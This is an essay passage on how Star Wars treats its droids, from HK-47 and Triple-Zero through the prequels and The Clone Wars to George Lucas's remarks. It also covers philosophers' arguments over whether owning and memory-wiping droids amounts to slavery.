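The comic versions keep C-3PO's manners but remove his goodwill. HK-47 is an assassin droid in the video game *Knights of the Old Republic* (2003, Legends). David Gaider, who wrote most of his part, had a spare week and little enthusiasm for the job, according to Vice's *The Evil ‘Star Wars’ Robot Who Owns the Term ‘Meatbag’*. HK-47 labels each remark before making it ("Commentary:", "Explanation:"), addresses his owner as master and calls human beings "meatbags". Gaider based HK-47's history on *The Littlest Hobo*, a Canadian television series about a German shepherd that wanders from owner to owner and helps each of them. HK-47 also gives his owners what they want, but they all die as a result. C-3PO and R2-D2 had also passed between owners, without harming them.

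The player buys HK-47 on Tatooine, where he is wearing a restraining bolt. The player's character turns out to be Revan, a former villain who built HK-47 and whose memory the Jedi have erased. PCGamesN, a games site, reads this as a parody of the young Darth Vader building C-3PO. The twist also puts a human whose memory was wiped in charge of a droid. HK-47 says of his work, "Even if I did not enjoy killing, I would have no choice," and adds that, fortunately, he enjoys it very much. The player can install a pacifism module that makes him harmless, but it removes nearly all his personality, and even a virtuous Revan agrees never to use it again. PCGamesN compares him with another assassin droid in the game, which chose to become a pacifist and wouldn't go back. The comparison suggests that HK-47 could change but prefers not to, which would make him responsible for his killings in the way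 a person is and a weapon isn't.

Kieron Gillen introduced the canon droids Triple-Zero and BT-1 in Marvel's comic *Darth Vader* in 2015. Triple-Zero is a protocol droid and BT-1 is an astromech, and both work for Vader and for Doctor Aphra, a crooked archaeologist. Kotaku called them "malevolent automaton doppelgangers" of C-3PO and R2-D2 and wanted them to have their own series. Triple-Zero specialises in etiquette, translation and torture. Gillen has described him as a very English butler, like Daniels's C-3PO, but one who wants to skin people alive. Gillen considers him vaguely in favour of droids but mostly out for fun, with no good reason for his cruelty. A grievance against his owners would have given readers a reason to sympathise with him and weakened the joke.

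Triple-Zero does want to be free, though. In the later comic *Doctor Aphra*, he wrecks an auction Aphra has arranged and forces her to give him his freedom, according to Archivum. She ends up working for him against her will. Like Anderson, Gillen gave the wish for freedom to a machine that enjoys killing, which makes the villains lively but also makes restraining bolts and regular wipes look sensible. I-Five is a better argument against bolts and wipes because he wants much the same thing and is likeable.

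### The campaign for droid rights

A political movement for droid rights plays only a minor part in these stories. The fullest account in Legends is Gamepedia's *Droid Rights*, another text from *The Old Republic*. In the Empire of that period, slavery is legal and the question of droid rights is meaningless, because droids and slaves differ only in price. In the Republic, supporters of a Droid Rights Bill gain ground until HK-01's revolt ends their campaign. On the "rare occasions when they're asked", droids disagree. Some think it natural to be property, while others, usually those whose owners have mistreated them, compare restraining bolts to the shock collars that organic slaves wear. The text also says that unwiped droids seem to develop personalities. It calls the debate "ongoing", but the game's account of the revolt ends by saying that nobody raised the issue again.

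In Legends, the law that follows the revolt treats droids as dangerous property. Under Archivum's *Droid Statutes*, the owner generally answers for a droid's crime. If the court finds the owner guilty, the droid's memory is usually wiped and the droid is auctioned to pay for the trial. Campaigners could appeal to a separate law on the rights of sentient beings, but Archivum's *Rights of Sentience* says it is unclear how the Republic decided who counted as sentient. Another writer treated the campaign as dark comedy. In Archivum's *Droid Abolitionist Movement*, extremists storm a shipping company to liberate its droids, and the terrified droids kill them all.

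The earliest canon reference to droid rights listed by Wookieepedia, the largest *Star Wars* fan encyclopedia, is an indirect one in a short 2016 comic about Triple-Zero and BT-1. Archivum's *The Misadventures of Triple-Zero and Beetee* describes them calling on an old mechanic for repairs while their owner is a prisoner elsewhere. The movement's arguments came later, in *Tales from Vandor* (2018), a book published alongside *Solo*. According to Wookieepedia's summary, campaigners argue that droids should have equal rights because the Galactic Constitution declares all sentients equal. They also argue that the constitution outlaws slavery and that a restraining bolt is a form of slavery. They protest against brutal working conditions and the daily risk that an owner will throw an injured droid away, and they ask why anyone recommends memory wipes to remove personality quirks if droids have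 no personalities.

Both appeals to the Constitution depend on droids being sentients, which owners deny. The question about wipes is harder for owners to avoid because it starts from what they do. An owner might reply that a "quirk" is only a fault, and that people clear a sluggish computer without supposing that they have hurt it. That reply is adequate for a machine that has only become slow or erratic, but it fits poorly with a droid that wants to leave or fears the wipe. Even so, the question doesn't establish as much as the campaigners need. It shows that owners act as if droids had personalities, but people also own dogs, which have personalities too. To claim equality under the Constitution, a droid would have to be more like I-Five, who remembers his promises and makes up his own mind.

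## The prequels and what George Lucas has said droids are

### A slave builds a servant

In *The Phantom Menace* (1999), Lucas's hero is himself property. Nine-year-old Anakin Skywalker and his mother, Shmi, belong to Watto, a junk dealer on Tatooine. Padmé, the queen of Naboo, visits Watto's shop disguised as a handmaiden and is bewildered to learn that the boy is a slave. In Lucasfilm's account of the meeting, he answers, "I'm a person and my name is Anakin." Padmé apologises.

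Anakin then takes Padmé home and shows her C-3PO, a droid he is building, who has no outer plating yet. "He's a protocol droid to help mom," Anakin explains, in dialogue reproduced by the study-guide site Shmoop. R2-D2 soon tells C-3PO that he is naked, and he is mortified. Lucas plays the scene warmly, since a boy who can't buy his mother's freedom has found a way to lighten her work. Neither Anakin nor Padmé connects the boy's protest a few minutes earlier with the new servant, who has enough of a self to be embarrassed.

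Anakin and Shmi tell their guests that every slave has a transmitter hidden in the body, so that an owner can blow up anyone who runs away. This is far crueller than a restraining bolt, but owners use both to keep their property from leaving. Anakin goes free after winning a race on which a Jedi, Qui-Gon Jinn, has made a bet with Watto. When he says goodbye to C-3PO, he promises to make sure his mother doesn't sell the droid. "Sell me?" asks C-3PO, horrified, as Anakin walks out. In the original script Anakin was "a little nicer", according to *Leaving Tatooine*. The joke depends on Shmi being able to sell C-3PO, although she is still a slave herself.

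R2-D2 enters the same film as one of several astromechs on the queen's ship. When a blockade fires on the ship, the crew sends them onto the hull to repair the shields. Enemy guns destroy the others, and R2-D2 finishes the repair. Reel World Theology's *Imago Droid* points out that nobody establishes whether the droids volunteered, although the humans then praise R2-D2 as a hero, which would be an odd way to talk about a part of the ship. Nobody mentions the destroyed astromechs. The queen's decoy asks for R2-D2's number, thanks him and tells a handmaiden to clean him up. The handmaiden is Padmé, the real queen, so the highest-ranking person on board scrubs the droid.

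Six years later, *Revenge of the Sith* ended with an order to wipe C-3PO's memory. Bail Organa hands both droids to the captain of his ship and tells him to treat them well and clean them up, then adds, "Have the protocol droid's mind wiped." C-3PO replies, "Oh, no." Lucas needed some way to explain why C-3PO knows nothing about Anakin or his children in the 1977 film. R2-D2 has seen nearly as much but keeps his memory, presumably because he is better at keeping quiet.

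Lucas makes it clear that Anakin's slavery is wrong, even though Qui-Gon says he hasn't come to Tatooine to free slaves. Lucas seems to have noticed the likeness between Anakin and C-3PO, since the joke about selling the droid depends on it. But he used it only for a laugh, and no character in the three films objects to anyone owning a droid.

### Obi-Wan's joke and the battle droids

The prequels come closest to a theory of droid minds in a joke by Obi-Wan Kenobi. In *Attack of the Clones* (2002), he asks Dex, a diner owner, about a poisoned dart that the Jedi's analysis droids couldn't identify. Dex teases him that Jedi ought to know the difference between knowledge and wisdom. Obi-Wan replies that "if droids could think, there'd be none of us here", even though a droid waitress has just asked him, with some suspicion, what he wants with her boss.

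Taken seriously, Obi-Wan's remark is an argument that droids don't think, because thinking droids would have got rid of us and we are still here. The first premise is weak, since thinking droids might be fond of people, afraid of them, or controlled by restraining bolts. He also takes it for granted, apparently without meaning to admit it, that droids with minds would have reason to turn on their owners.

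The enemy in these films is an army of droids, built for the Separatists, the worlds trying to leave the Republic. The common battle droid is thin, beige and dim. In *The Phantom Menace*, one of them tries to work out whether to let Qui-Gon's party pass, gets stuck, and decides to arrest everyone. A single ship in orbit controls the whole army, and when Anakin blows it up, the droids on the ground slump over mid-battle. According to Pop Culture Detective's video essay *The Tragedy of Droids in Star Wars*, unfeeling enemies spare the filmmakers the moral complications of mass casualties and let the audience cheer as the heroes cut them to pieces.

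The enemy droids are not very unfeeling, though. They hesitate, grumble and yelp, and the films play these reactions for laughs. Lucas developed this comedy most fully in the second film, on the planet Geonosis. C-3PO wanders into a battle droid factory, exclaims that machines making machines is perverse, and loses his head to the assembly line. (Lucasfilm's *Geonosis Droid Factory* calls this "an industrial accident".) The line puts his head on a battle droid's body and a battle droid's head on his. He then marches out to fight the Jedi, appalled by the threats he hears himself shouting. Only R2-D2 comes to help, dragging C-3PO's head back to his own body and welding it on. The joke depends on C-3PO having a will of his own, which the new body overrides. It also suggests that a beloved character needs only a different body to become a target.

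### Clones and droids as doubles

The Republic fights the droids with clones, soldiers grown from the cells of one man. *The Clone Wars*, an animated series that Lucas helped make, is set during this war and gives many of the clones their own names, haircuts and opinions. In *Resisting Their Programming*, Kee (2023) argues that the writers develop the clones as persons but keep using them as objects, much as they do with droids.

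Her best evidence comes from a story in the sixth season. A clone named Tup kills a Jedi during a battle, and his friend Fives investigates with a medical droid, AZI-3. Fives learns that every clone has a chip in his brain that will one day make him turn on the Jedi, and that Tup's has gone off early. AZI-3 remarks that he and Fives are both only numbers, and Fives objects that he has a nickname. When their minders lead them away, AZI-3 tells him that they are both going to be reprogrammed. The clones' makers call Tup defective and argue with a Jedi over who owns the clones. "I'm not hardware," Fives protests. "I'm a human being."

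Fives doesn't extend the point to his companion. In an exchange quoted in Wookieepedia's *Droid*, he dismisses AZI-3 as just a droid who can't know what it is like to have a brother. AZI-3 apologises and says he has always wanted human feelings but doesn't have them. A being that is sorry and has always wanted something seems to have feelings already, so the writers were probably after pathos more than a theory of droid minds.

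Kee borrows the idea of "bare life" from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who uses it for people whom a state has placed outside its protection, so that it can kill them or send them to die without anybody calling it murder. Soldiers often enter this condition by choice, but the Republic has clones made for it, and the Separatists do the same with droids. The Separatists consider their army more humane because it sends no living beings to die. One clone, Cut Lawquane, has deserted to become a farmer and a father. When he says he is exercising his freedom to choose, Captain Rex, the most prominent clone in the series, tells him that the choice isn't his to make.

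Kee also examines a joke from the seventh season. Mace Windu, a senior Jedi, introduces himself to a roomful of battle droids, mentions that he has destroyed more than a hundred thousand of their kind, and offers them the chance to lay down their weapons and be "reprogrammed to serve a better purpose". The droids open fire. Kee points out that the offer is inconsistent, because Windu treats the droids as able to weigh a proposal while proposing to remove whatever they would weigh it with. Droids that can't think are not evil and there is no use in talking to them, but if these droids can think, the heroes have been killing thinking beings by the thousand and joking about it.

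Kee thinks viewers put up with this because the value they place on a droid's life depends less on any mark of personhood than on whether they know the droid individually. The thought of someone killing R2-D2 horrifies them, yet they watch nameless droids explode without worry, and Kee finds the same pattern with clones. Her description of audiences is convincing, but it applies to more than droids. War films have always killed off extras whom nobody mourns, and no one concludes from this that the extras' characters feel nothing. The droids differ from those extras because the heroes share the audience's indifference to them.

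Gregor, a clone who appears in the fifth season of The Clone Wars, is almost a human C-3PO. He has lost his memory, and the owner of a diner in a desert town has tricked him into believing he is obliged to work there. A squad of droids led by a tiny alien colonel finds him and helps him escape, and he returns to the army. Kee finds the episode's idea of freedom strange, since Gregor leaves one master for another. The droids who rescue him are also property, but they go back to work and nobody mentions their freedom.

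### R2-D2 goes missing, and AP-5 gets loose

In a two-part story from the first season of *The Clone Wars* (2008), Anakin loses R2-D2 in a space battle. Obi-Wan tells him that R2-D2 is only a droid and that a Jedi shouldn't form attachments. Obi-Wan changes his mind about the search when he learns that Anakin has never wiped R2-D2's memory, which is full of military secrets. Meanwhile, a scrap dealer has sold R2-D2 to the Separatist general Grievous, whose technicians take him apart to get at the secrets. The rescue goes ahead because Anakin's wish to get his friend back happens to coincide with the army's need to recover its information.

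Anakin's replacement astromech, the gold R3-S6, turns out to be a spy. He and R2-D2 fight at the end, and R2-D2 sends him to his destruction. This complicates Kee's account a little, because it suggests that knowing a droid by name doesn't help it much if it is on the wrong side. Viewers have known R3-S6 for two episodes, and Anakin's apprentice has given him a pet name, but nothing in the story prompts them to feel sorry for him or to wonder whether a droid programmed to spy could have done anything else.

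R2-D2 is nearly lost again in the fifth season, soon after Gregor's escape. He stays aboard a ship packed with explosives and detonates it before it can reach a Republic space station. Anakin searches the wreckage for him and has him rebuilt. The lighter episodes between these two stories include one from 2011 in which C-3PO and R2-D2 wander from planet to planet. Lucasfilm's *"Nomad Droids" Episode Guide* calls it a "bizarre caper." Anakin, who was once a slave, is the most devoted droid owner in the franchise, but he never asks R2-D2 whether he would like to be free.

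The successor series, *Rebels*, is set about fifteen years later, under the Empire. In a 2016 episode, its bad-tempered astromech, Chopper, stows away on an Imperial freighter and meets AP-5, voiced by Stephen Stanton in a weary, disdainful manner reminiscent of Alan Rickman. AP-5 was a navigator in the Clone Wars. Now the Empire has him counting cargo under a captain who bullies him, and he wears a restraining bolt. After Chopper removes it, AP-5 turns against the captain, warns the rebels away from a trap and joins them.

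In the 1977 film, Luke removes R2-D2's restraining bolt to see the rest of a recording. Chopper also acts partly out of self-interest when he frees AP-5, because he wants help, but AP-5 knows what the bolt has been doing to him and what he wants to do without it. The writers gave AP-5 a grievance, a past and a choice, and they also made him funny. He is soon taking inventory for the rebels, whom he finds disorganised. In a later episode he drifts into open space, finds himself alone at last among some floating creatures, and sings about how happy he is. He is very annoyed when his friends rescue him.

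*Rebels* also returned to the battle droids. In another 2016 episode, which Kee discusses, the heroes find a company of them that never shut down when the war ended. Their commander insists on one last battle against Rex and his friends to settle who was superior. Ezra, a young Jedi who grew up after the war, asks what became of everyone. The Jedi are dead, and the Empire has retired the clones and switched off the droids. "None of you were meant to win," he concludes. Discover's *Why Star Wars Space Nazis Shun Killer Robots* likewise describes the Separatists and their machines as puppets of Palpatine, the politician who used the war to make himself emperor. Ezra is unusual among the franchise's heroes in counting droids among the war's victims.

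### Lucas on droids, 1977 to 2024

Lucas has talked about droids for nearly fifty years, mostly in passing. In an August 1977 *Rolling Stone* interview, quoted in Wookieepedia's *Droid*, he told Paul Scanlon that "droids are servants of man" who do as people command. He called them his favourite people and said he wanted to give "a little equal time" to robots, who he said had taken a lot of abuse over the years and never had a chance to prove themselves. In a documentary from the same year, which Pop Culture Detective quotes, he said he had found it most intriguing to take two robots and "make them into human beings".

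Wookieepedia's *Droid rights (movement)* reports that a collectible art book sold with the home release of *Solo* in 2018 credits Lucas with devising droid rights, activism and autonomy in the early 2000s. If he did, the idea left no trace in the films he was making then. The idea also predates Star Wars, since Mari Wolf wrote about droids going on strike in 1952. Lucas may plausibly have noted it during development, but that would show at most that he once considered it worth a story.

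In 2004 Lucas took what looks like the opposite view, saying that droids have no soul. He said this in *The Characters of Star Wars*, a short documentary included with the DVDs of the original trilogy, and again in a *Rolling Stone* interview with Gavin Edwards in June 2005. According to Wookieepedia's paraphrase, he conceded that R2-D2 and C-3PO are very human but said they are only programmed to act that way. By 2004 he had released five of his six films, and other writers had been publishing droid stories under his licence for decades. These dates don't support Looper's excuse for his claim that droids aren't sentient, which is that he could hardly have foreseen in the mid-1970s how many droid stories would follow.

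Lucas's best-known remark about droids dates from 24 May 2024, when he spoke at the Cannes film festival. Critics had complained that his casts were all white men, and he answered that most of the characters are aliens and that the films teach people to accept one another. Perry (2024), in *George Lucas hits back at Star Wars diversity criticism*, reports that Lucas then said robots are the ones who face discrimination in *Star Wars*. "People are always discriminating against something," Lucas said, and it would happen to robots sooner or later. He thought it was already starting with AI, since people were saying they couldn't trust it. Looper's *George Lucas Fired Back At Critics* says he named the one group of "sentient beings" that meets with prejudice in the films, but "sentient" is Looper's word for what Lucas called "something".

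The remark is only partly true of his films. The bartender who turns away C-3PO and R2-D2 fits it well. But *The Phantom Menace* is about a human slave, and in it the amphibious Gungans and the humans of Naboo despise each other until they need an alliance. His comparison with AI is also less flattering to robots than he may have intended. Refusing to serve somebody is different from doubting that a machine is reliable, and people in *Star Wars* have reason to doubt. According to Wookieepedia's *Droid*, many people under the Empire feared droids because they remembered the droid armies of the Clone Wars. The Imperial Senate banned programming that would let the Empire's droids harm organic beings, and a manufacturer got around the ban by selling its droid soldiers as "security droids".

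Lucas's statements of 1977 and 2004 are easy to reconcile, since a writer can love his robots, write them as people and still think of them as machines. Those of 2004 and 2024 are harder to reconcile, because discrimination normally has a victim, and it is difficult to see how something with no inner life could be one. Lucas could reply that the bartender's scene uses C-3PO only to show an audience what prejudice looks like when aimed at a target no one has yet learned to hate, and that the target needn't feel anything for this to work. This makes his remarks consistent, but it turns the droids into stand-ins for human victims. The art book's claim is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, because a campaign for the autonomy of machines that only act like people would be a mistake, unless Lucas meant the campaign as satire.

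### Souls, programming and the Force

"Soul" can mean several things. If it means an immaterial part that survives death, many people doubt that humans have one but still think torture harms people. If it means an inner life, then Lucas was denying that droids feel, which would matter a great deal, but the word "soul" adds nothing to the denial. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Many of his contemporaries believed that animals had no immortal souls, but he could object to cruelty without settling that.

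In Reel World Theology's *Imago Droid*, David Atwell notes that Christian theology reserves the soul for humans, while some of the Eastern traditions that influenced Lucas find souls in animals and even objects. He doubts that the answer matters much for droids. He argues that how people treat other created things reveals more about the people, and changes their hearts. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about animals. He believed we owe them nothing directly, but that someone who is cruel to a dog becomes harder towards human beings. This kind of argument would count against the torture chamber in *Return of the Jedi*, but it has little force against Bail Organa, who politely orders C-3PO's memory wipe and asks his captain to treat the droids well. To explain what is wrong with that order, one has to say that C-3PO himself loses something.

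The word "programmed", like "soul", doesn't settle whether a droid feels anything. It only explains where the droid's behaviour comes from. The clones in *The Clone Wars* have genes altered for obedience and a chip in each of their brains, and when the order comes, nearly all of them turn on the Jedi. Yet no one concludes from this that the clone Fives wasn't really frightened. A defender of Lucas can answer that clones have human brains, which we know can feel, whereas we have only a droid's behaviour to go on. That is a sensible reason for caution about a real machine, but with a film character we can also consider what the film encourages us to believe.

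Exclusion from the Force looks more serious, because in *Star Wars* the Force binds all living things together. Wookieepedia's *Droid* reports that droids can't use the Force and that Jedi can't sense them in it, except perhaps as empty spots. *The Phantom Menace* added a biological reason. Qui-Gon measures Anakin's potential with a blood sample and explains that the Force communicates with people through microscopic creatures in their cells. Droids have no cells, so they can't host these creatures. In the comics, the murderous protocol droid Triple-Zero wonders whether an engine running on human blood might give a droid access to the Force.

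Droids' absence from the Force may therefore show only that they aren't made of living tissue, which was already known. The Yuuzhan Vong, alien invaders in the Expanded Universe novels, are a useful test case. Jedi can't sense them in the Force at all, but they are flesh and blood, and they feel pain so keenly that they have built a religion around it. General Grievous is a different problem because he is a living brain and a few organs in a droid's body. In the run-up to *Revenge of the Sith*, the official website published an essay by Abel G. Peña on how droids and technology relate to the Force. Urquhart (2007), in *Droids, Technology, and the Force*, reads the essay as being about where consciousness comes from, and thinks Grievous embodies its awkward questions.

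The Force may explain the heroes' indifference to droids better than it justifies it. When the Empire destroys a planet in the 1977 film, Obi-Wan feels millions of people cry out. He would presumably feel nothing if the Empire melted down a million droids. A Jedi who relies on this sense could overlook much suffering in good faith, and might well joke about droids as Obi-Wan does in the diner.

### Can Lucas settle it?

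None of this settles whether droids feel, and Lucas said that they were only acting. Whether his saying so makes it true is a question in the philosophy of fiction. Much that is true in a story appears nowhere in its text. Arthur Conan Doyle never says that Sherlock Holmes has only two nostrils, but readers are right to assume it. The American philosopher David Lewis tried to explain why in "Truth in Fiction" (1978). He proposed taking all the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact and keeping those that differ least from a chosen background. Whatever is true in all of those worlds is true in the story. The background can be either the real world or the world as the story's original public generally believed it to be.

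If we fill in the story with facts about the real world, whether C-3PO has feelings depends on the facts about minds. He has them, whatever Lucas believed, if behaving as he does, for the reasons he does, is enough for feeling. If feeling requires living tissue, he probably doesn't, and nobody knows which view is right. If we fill in the story with the public's beliefs instead, the answer depends on what audiences in 1977 took for granted, and most of them surely thought that real machines felt nothing. But Lewis also let stories inherit conventions from other stories, so that a dragon breathes fire even if its author doesn't mention it. Audiences had known since *The Wizard of Oz* that a metal man who frets and weeps has feelings, and droids such as I-Five and IG-88 have since strengthened that convention.

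Another American philosopher, Kendall Walton, focused on what a work directs its audience to imagine. His *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) suits the droids better, because a film can firmly direct the imagination without stating anything. On Walton's view, the droids in the films have feelings because the audience is meant to imagine that they do. When R2-D2 rolls alone through the canyon to ominous music, we are supposed to imagine that he is in danger and afraid. A viewer who imagines a machine making noises and feeling nothing has misunderstood the scene. The battle droids' yelps are funny only to someone who hears them as alarm, so even there the audience imagines a little fear and then laughs at it.

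Lucas might still overrule the audience, if authors have that power. W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley denied that they do in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), arguing that critics should look for a poem's meaning in the poem and not write to the poet to ask. Other philosophers let an author's intentions decide only between readings that the work leaves open. J. K. Rowling announced in 2007, after the last Harry Potter novel, that the headmaster Dumbledore was gay. Nothing in the books rules this out and some things suggest it, so on this second view her word can count. Lucas's remark has less support in his films. To accept it, viewers would have to reinterpret nearly every scene in which a droid is frightened, loyal or sad. The only line that supports it is Obi-Wan's joke, and Obi-Wan is not always reliable, since he also tells Luke that Darth Vader killed his father and later defends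 this as true "from a certain point of view".

Lucas had an unusual chance to settle the matter because he repeatedly revised the original trilogy after its release. He changed creatures, dialogue and who shoots first in a gunfight. At Cannes, he defended a filmmaker's right to realise what he had imagined, according to Festival de Cannes' *An encounter with George Lucas*. The 2004 DVDs that included his remark about souls also included newly altered versions of all three films, but he left C-3PO as anxious as before.

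Lucas is no longer the only author, and books published since he sold the company contradict him. According to Wookieepedia, they describe droids who feel happiness, pain and sadness, and a Rebel Alliance that regards droids as sentient beings, not property. A 2022 comic refers to the "neural core" as a droid's soul. One reference book is presented as the work of a battle droid, who finds it "a little rude" of humans to sort droids into five classes. Lewis suggested dividing a story that contradicts itself into consistent parts and asking what is true in each. Lucas's remark might then be true of the droid army in *The Phantom Menace*, which collapses when its control ship explodes, but false of AP-5.

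An author's power to decide what is true in a story also has limits. Philosophers since David Hume have noticed that readers will accept dragons and faster-than-light travel on an author's word, but balk at being told that a cruelty was right. Walton's example is a story that declares a mother justified in killing her baby because it was a girl. Readers blame the author for that sentence instead of taking it as a fact about the story's world. Lucas can perhaps make it true that C-3PO has no soul, but his word can't make it acceptable to own and erase someone who feels what C-3PO appears to feel.

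## Critics and philosophers call it slavery, 2005 to 2020

### How the charge grew

The American philosopher Robert Arp (2005) published *"If Droids Could Think . . ."* the same year Lucas told *Rolling Stone* that droids have no soul. Arp took the title from Obi-Wan's joke and made an accusation in the subtitle, "Droids as Slaves and Persons". The chapter appeared in *Star Wars and Philosophy*, a collection for general readers. A critic who calls droids slaves has to show that they are persons or something close to it, because someone who owns a car isn't a slaveholder, however badly he treats it.

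The charge reached a wider public in June 2013, when the journalist Erik Sofge wrote about droids for the online magazine *Slate*. "George Lucas doesn't care about metal people," he wrote, echoing what the rapper Kanye West had said about George W. Bush and black people after Hurricane Katrina. Sofge found it odd that a children's story so friendly to aliens gives its machines the capacity for fear and then has them tortured and killed to amuse the audience. He also defended C-3PO, whose cowardice looks like good sense in a galaxy where owners do deactivate droids. The American law professor Ilya Somin replied in *The Plight of Star Wars' Droids*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy that quotes Sofge at length. Somin agreed with him but was more interested in why so few viewers, himself included, had minded.

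A month later the critic Emmet Asher-Perrin (2013), in *Feral Ewoks and Other Disturbing Things That Star Wars Slides Right By*, focused on how droids are controlled. Asher-Perrin compared regular memory wipes to giving a human a concussion at every sign of an emerging personality, and asked why a droid would run away unless it disliked the work or didn't want an owner. Asher-Perrin found it even more unsettling that C-3PO and R2-D2 become part of their owners' family, because those owners know a droid can be a friend and still give no thought to the others. Asher-Perrin also thought the pair have so much personality because nobody has wiped them, which is doubtful, since C-3PO is as fussy after the wipe in *Revenge of the Sith* as before it. In the films a wipe erases a droid's memories but can leave its personality intact. The idea that wipes destroy personality comes mostly from the tie-in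 fiction.

Jonathan V. Last compared droid servitude to American slavery scene by scene in *Are Droids Slaves?*, published in the Washington Free Beacon in December 2015, the month *The Force Awakens* opened. He likened R2-D2's capture to the kidnapping of Kunta Kinte in the television series *Roots*, the hold of the Jawas' vehicle to a slave ship, and the line-up outside Owen's farm to a slave market. He compared EV-9D9, the droid who supervises Jabba's torture chamber, to Stephen, the house slave in *Django Unchained* who helps his master control the other slaves. Last also argued that the Empire is more enlightened than the Rebels, because the Rebels depend on unpaid droids while Darth Vader hires two droid bounty hunters, IG-88 and 4-LOM, on the same terms as the organic ones.

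That conclusion is partly a provocation, as Last also calls the Empire's destruction of an inhabited planet prudent. Two freelance killers are also weak evidence of a policy. A post on the parenting site GeekDad the same month drew the opposite conclusion, because the Imperial officer who lets the escape pod go never considers that droids could be a threat. But it agreed with Last about the Rebels, who seat astromechs on the outside of their fighters, exposed to enemy fire and quite possibly without their consent.

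Philosophers writing about the rights of machines made little use of the films. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) found *Star Wars* in 16 of the works it surveyed, or 5.9 per cent, behind *Star Trek* and *R.U.R.* These works usually cited it as a familiar example of a robot. An exception is James Okapal's *Of Battle Droids and Zillo Beasts* (2015), which uses the franchise to explain what moral status is. (A zillo beast is a giant reptile in *The Clone Wars*.) Okapal drew distinctions that the critics who called droid servitude slavery had mostly not used.

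A 2020 video essay by Pop Culture Detective defines slavery as a property relationship between two intelligent beings that gives one of them absolute power over the other. It judges whether droids are sentient by how the films develop and frame them as characters, rather than by laboratory tests. By that standard, the favourite droids are plainly sentient. The essay criticizes the writers for relying on that sentience when they want the audience to love a droid and ignoring it when they want a laugh.

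### The argument in steps

The critics seldom set their argument out in order. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Droids show fear, loyalty and choice. C-3PO begs Luke not to deactivate him, and R2-D2 tricks Luke into removing his restraining bolt so that he can carry a message to Kenobi.
2. Beings that show these things have moral status. The torture chamber in *Return of the Jedi* depends on this, because the screams would horrify nobody if the victims didn't matter.
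3. To own, sell and rewrite such beings is slavery. The Jawas sell both droids to Owen, who orders a wipe for R2-D2, and Bail Organa orders one for C-3PO.
4. The heroes do this, and the films do not mark it as wrong. Luke gives both droids to Jabba as part of a plan, and no human or alien reproaches him.

Last relies heavily on Luke's remark that he has never seen such devotion in a droid. Last says that devotion implies choice, and choice implies free will. But few people would conclude that a devoted sheepdog has free will. R2-D2's trick is better evidence. Alan Jern, a cognitive scientist writing in the science magazine Nautilus, points out that R2-D2 has to work out what Luke wants and use it to manipulate him, which children seldom manage before the age of three or four. Jern borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", in which we predict what something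 will do by assuming that it acts sensibly on its goals. Jern suggests that the better this works, the more willing we are to believe the thing has a mind.

It also works rather well on a chess program, but hardly anyone thinks a chess program dreads losing. R2-D2's cunning shows that he can plan, but the critics have to rely on other moments to show feeling, such as C-3PO's pleading, or the dejection of BB-8, the ball-shaped droid of the sequels, when he hears that his owner has died. Another article in Nautilus notes that the novel of *The Force Awakens* calls BB-8 "very concerned". Like the word "terrified" in the 1977 script, that description comes from the writer rather than the droid, though it might be a figure of speech.

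Showing that droids have moral status is not enough to show that they are slaves. If droids had only fear and loyalty, they would be like dogs, and Jabba's torture chamber would be cruel but the sale on the Lars farm might be acceptable. To call droids slaves, the critics must also show that they reason, talk, remember and have views about their own future. C-3PO and R2-D2 easily meet that standard, but a power droid, a walking battery that says "gonk", may not meet it.

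Writers also define "slavery" differently. Pop Culture Detective defines it by the owner's power, so C-3PO is a slave even when he is perfectly happy. Others think someone is a slave only if he has to work against his will. By that definition, a contented C-3PO might be only a servant until somebody sells him or sends him to Jabba.

### Okapal's three questions

Okapal took his distinctions from the philosopher Benjamin Hale and explained them more fully in a later essay on the novelist Philip K. Dick. That essay, *Disentangling Human Nature from Moral Status* (Okapal 2023), separates three questions that people confuse when they argue about whether androids are "human". Relevance concerns which properties matter, such as the ability to feel pain or to reason. Considerability concerns whether a being with those properties is among the things we must take into account when we decide what to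 do. Significance concerns how much that being counts. *Consider the Xenobot* summarises Hale similarly, as asking who falls within the scope of morality, what we must consider about them, and how heavily.

Ceravolo, Cinti and Mortini (2016), in their review of *The Ultimate Star Wars and Philosophy*, write that Okapal's 2015 chapter applies the three ideas to various species and characters. The battle droid in *The Phantom Menace* who can't work out whether to let Qui-Gon pass is a good illustration, as is R2-D2.

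If pain is the relevant property, both droids have some claim, since battle droids yelp when a lightsaber is coming and R2-D2 screams when the Jawas shoot him. A follower of Immanuel Kant would look for rational agency instead. R2-D2 makes plans, tells lies and disobeys orders for his own reasons. The battle droid got stuck on a simple decision and will slump over when a ship in orbit blows up, so a Kantian would probably include R2-D2 and exclude the battle droid.

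Even if R2-D2 and the battle droid both belong to the moral community, the Jedi need not treat them alike. Okapal explains that a utilitarian gives equal pains equal weight whoever feels them, but R2-D2 also has friends, memories and a mission to lose, while the battle droid seems to have very little. Other philosophers hold that all members of the moral community have equal rights. Even they could let Qui-Gon defend himself against an armed droid that is about to arrest him, as he might against an armed man. So a Jedi can accept that a battle droid matters morally and still fight it. He would have more trouble justifying the jokes, or Mace Windu's boast about how many battle droids he has destroyed.

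The distinctions also show where Obi-Wan goes wrong in *The Clone Wars* when he tells Anakin that the missing R2-D2 is only a droid. He may mean that R2-D2 doesn't count at all. He may also mean that one droid counts for less than the lives at stake in the search, which a general could defend. The writers let him shift from one claim to the other, as many people do when they say that something is "only" an animal.

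Okapal later became doubtful about the search for a property that confers moral status. In *Moral Status and Moral Agency in Science Fiction* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he discusses a passage from Orson Scott Card's novel *Speaker for the Dead* in which declaring an alien species to be fellow people shows that humans, not the aliens, have passed a threshold of moral maturity. Okapal suggests that philosophers should spend less time checking whether others qualify and more on what it takes to include them. Applied to *Star Wars*, this would shift attention from R2-D2's circuits to Luke's upbringing, which suits a coming-of-age story in which Luke learns to treat R2-D2 as a companion. But it fits poorly with the critics' argument. If a droid's moral status came from being recognised, the droids in the Jawas' hold would have none until someone was good enough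 to grant it, whereas the critics say that the Jawas already wrong them.

### "They only act that way"

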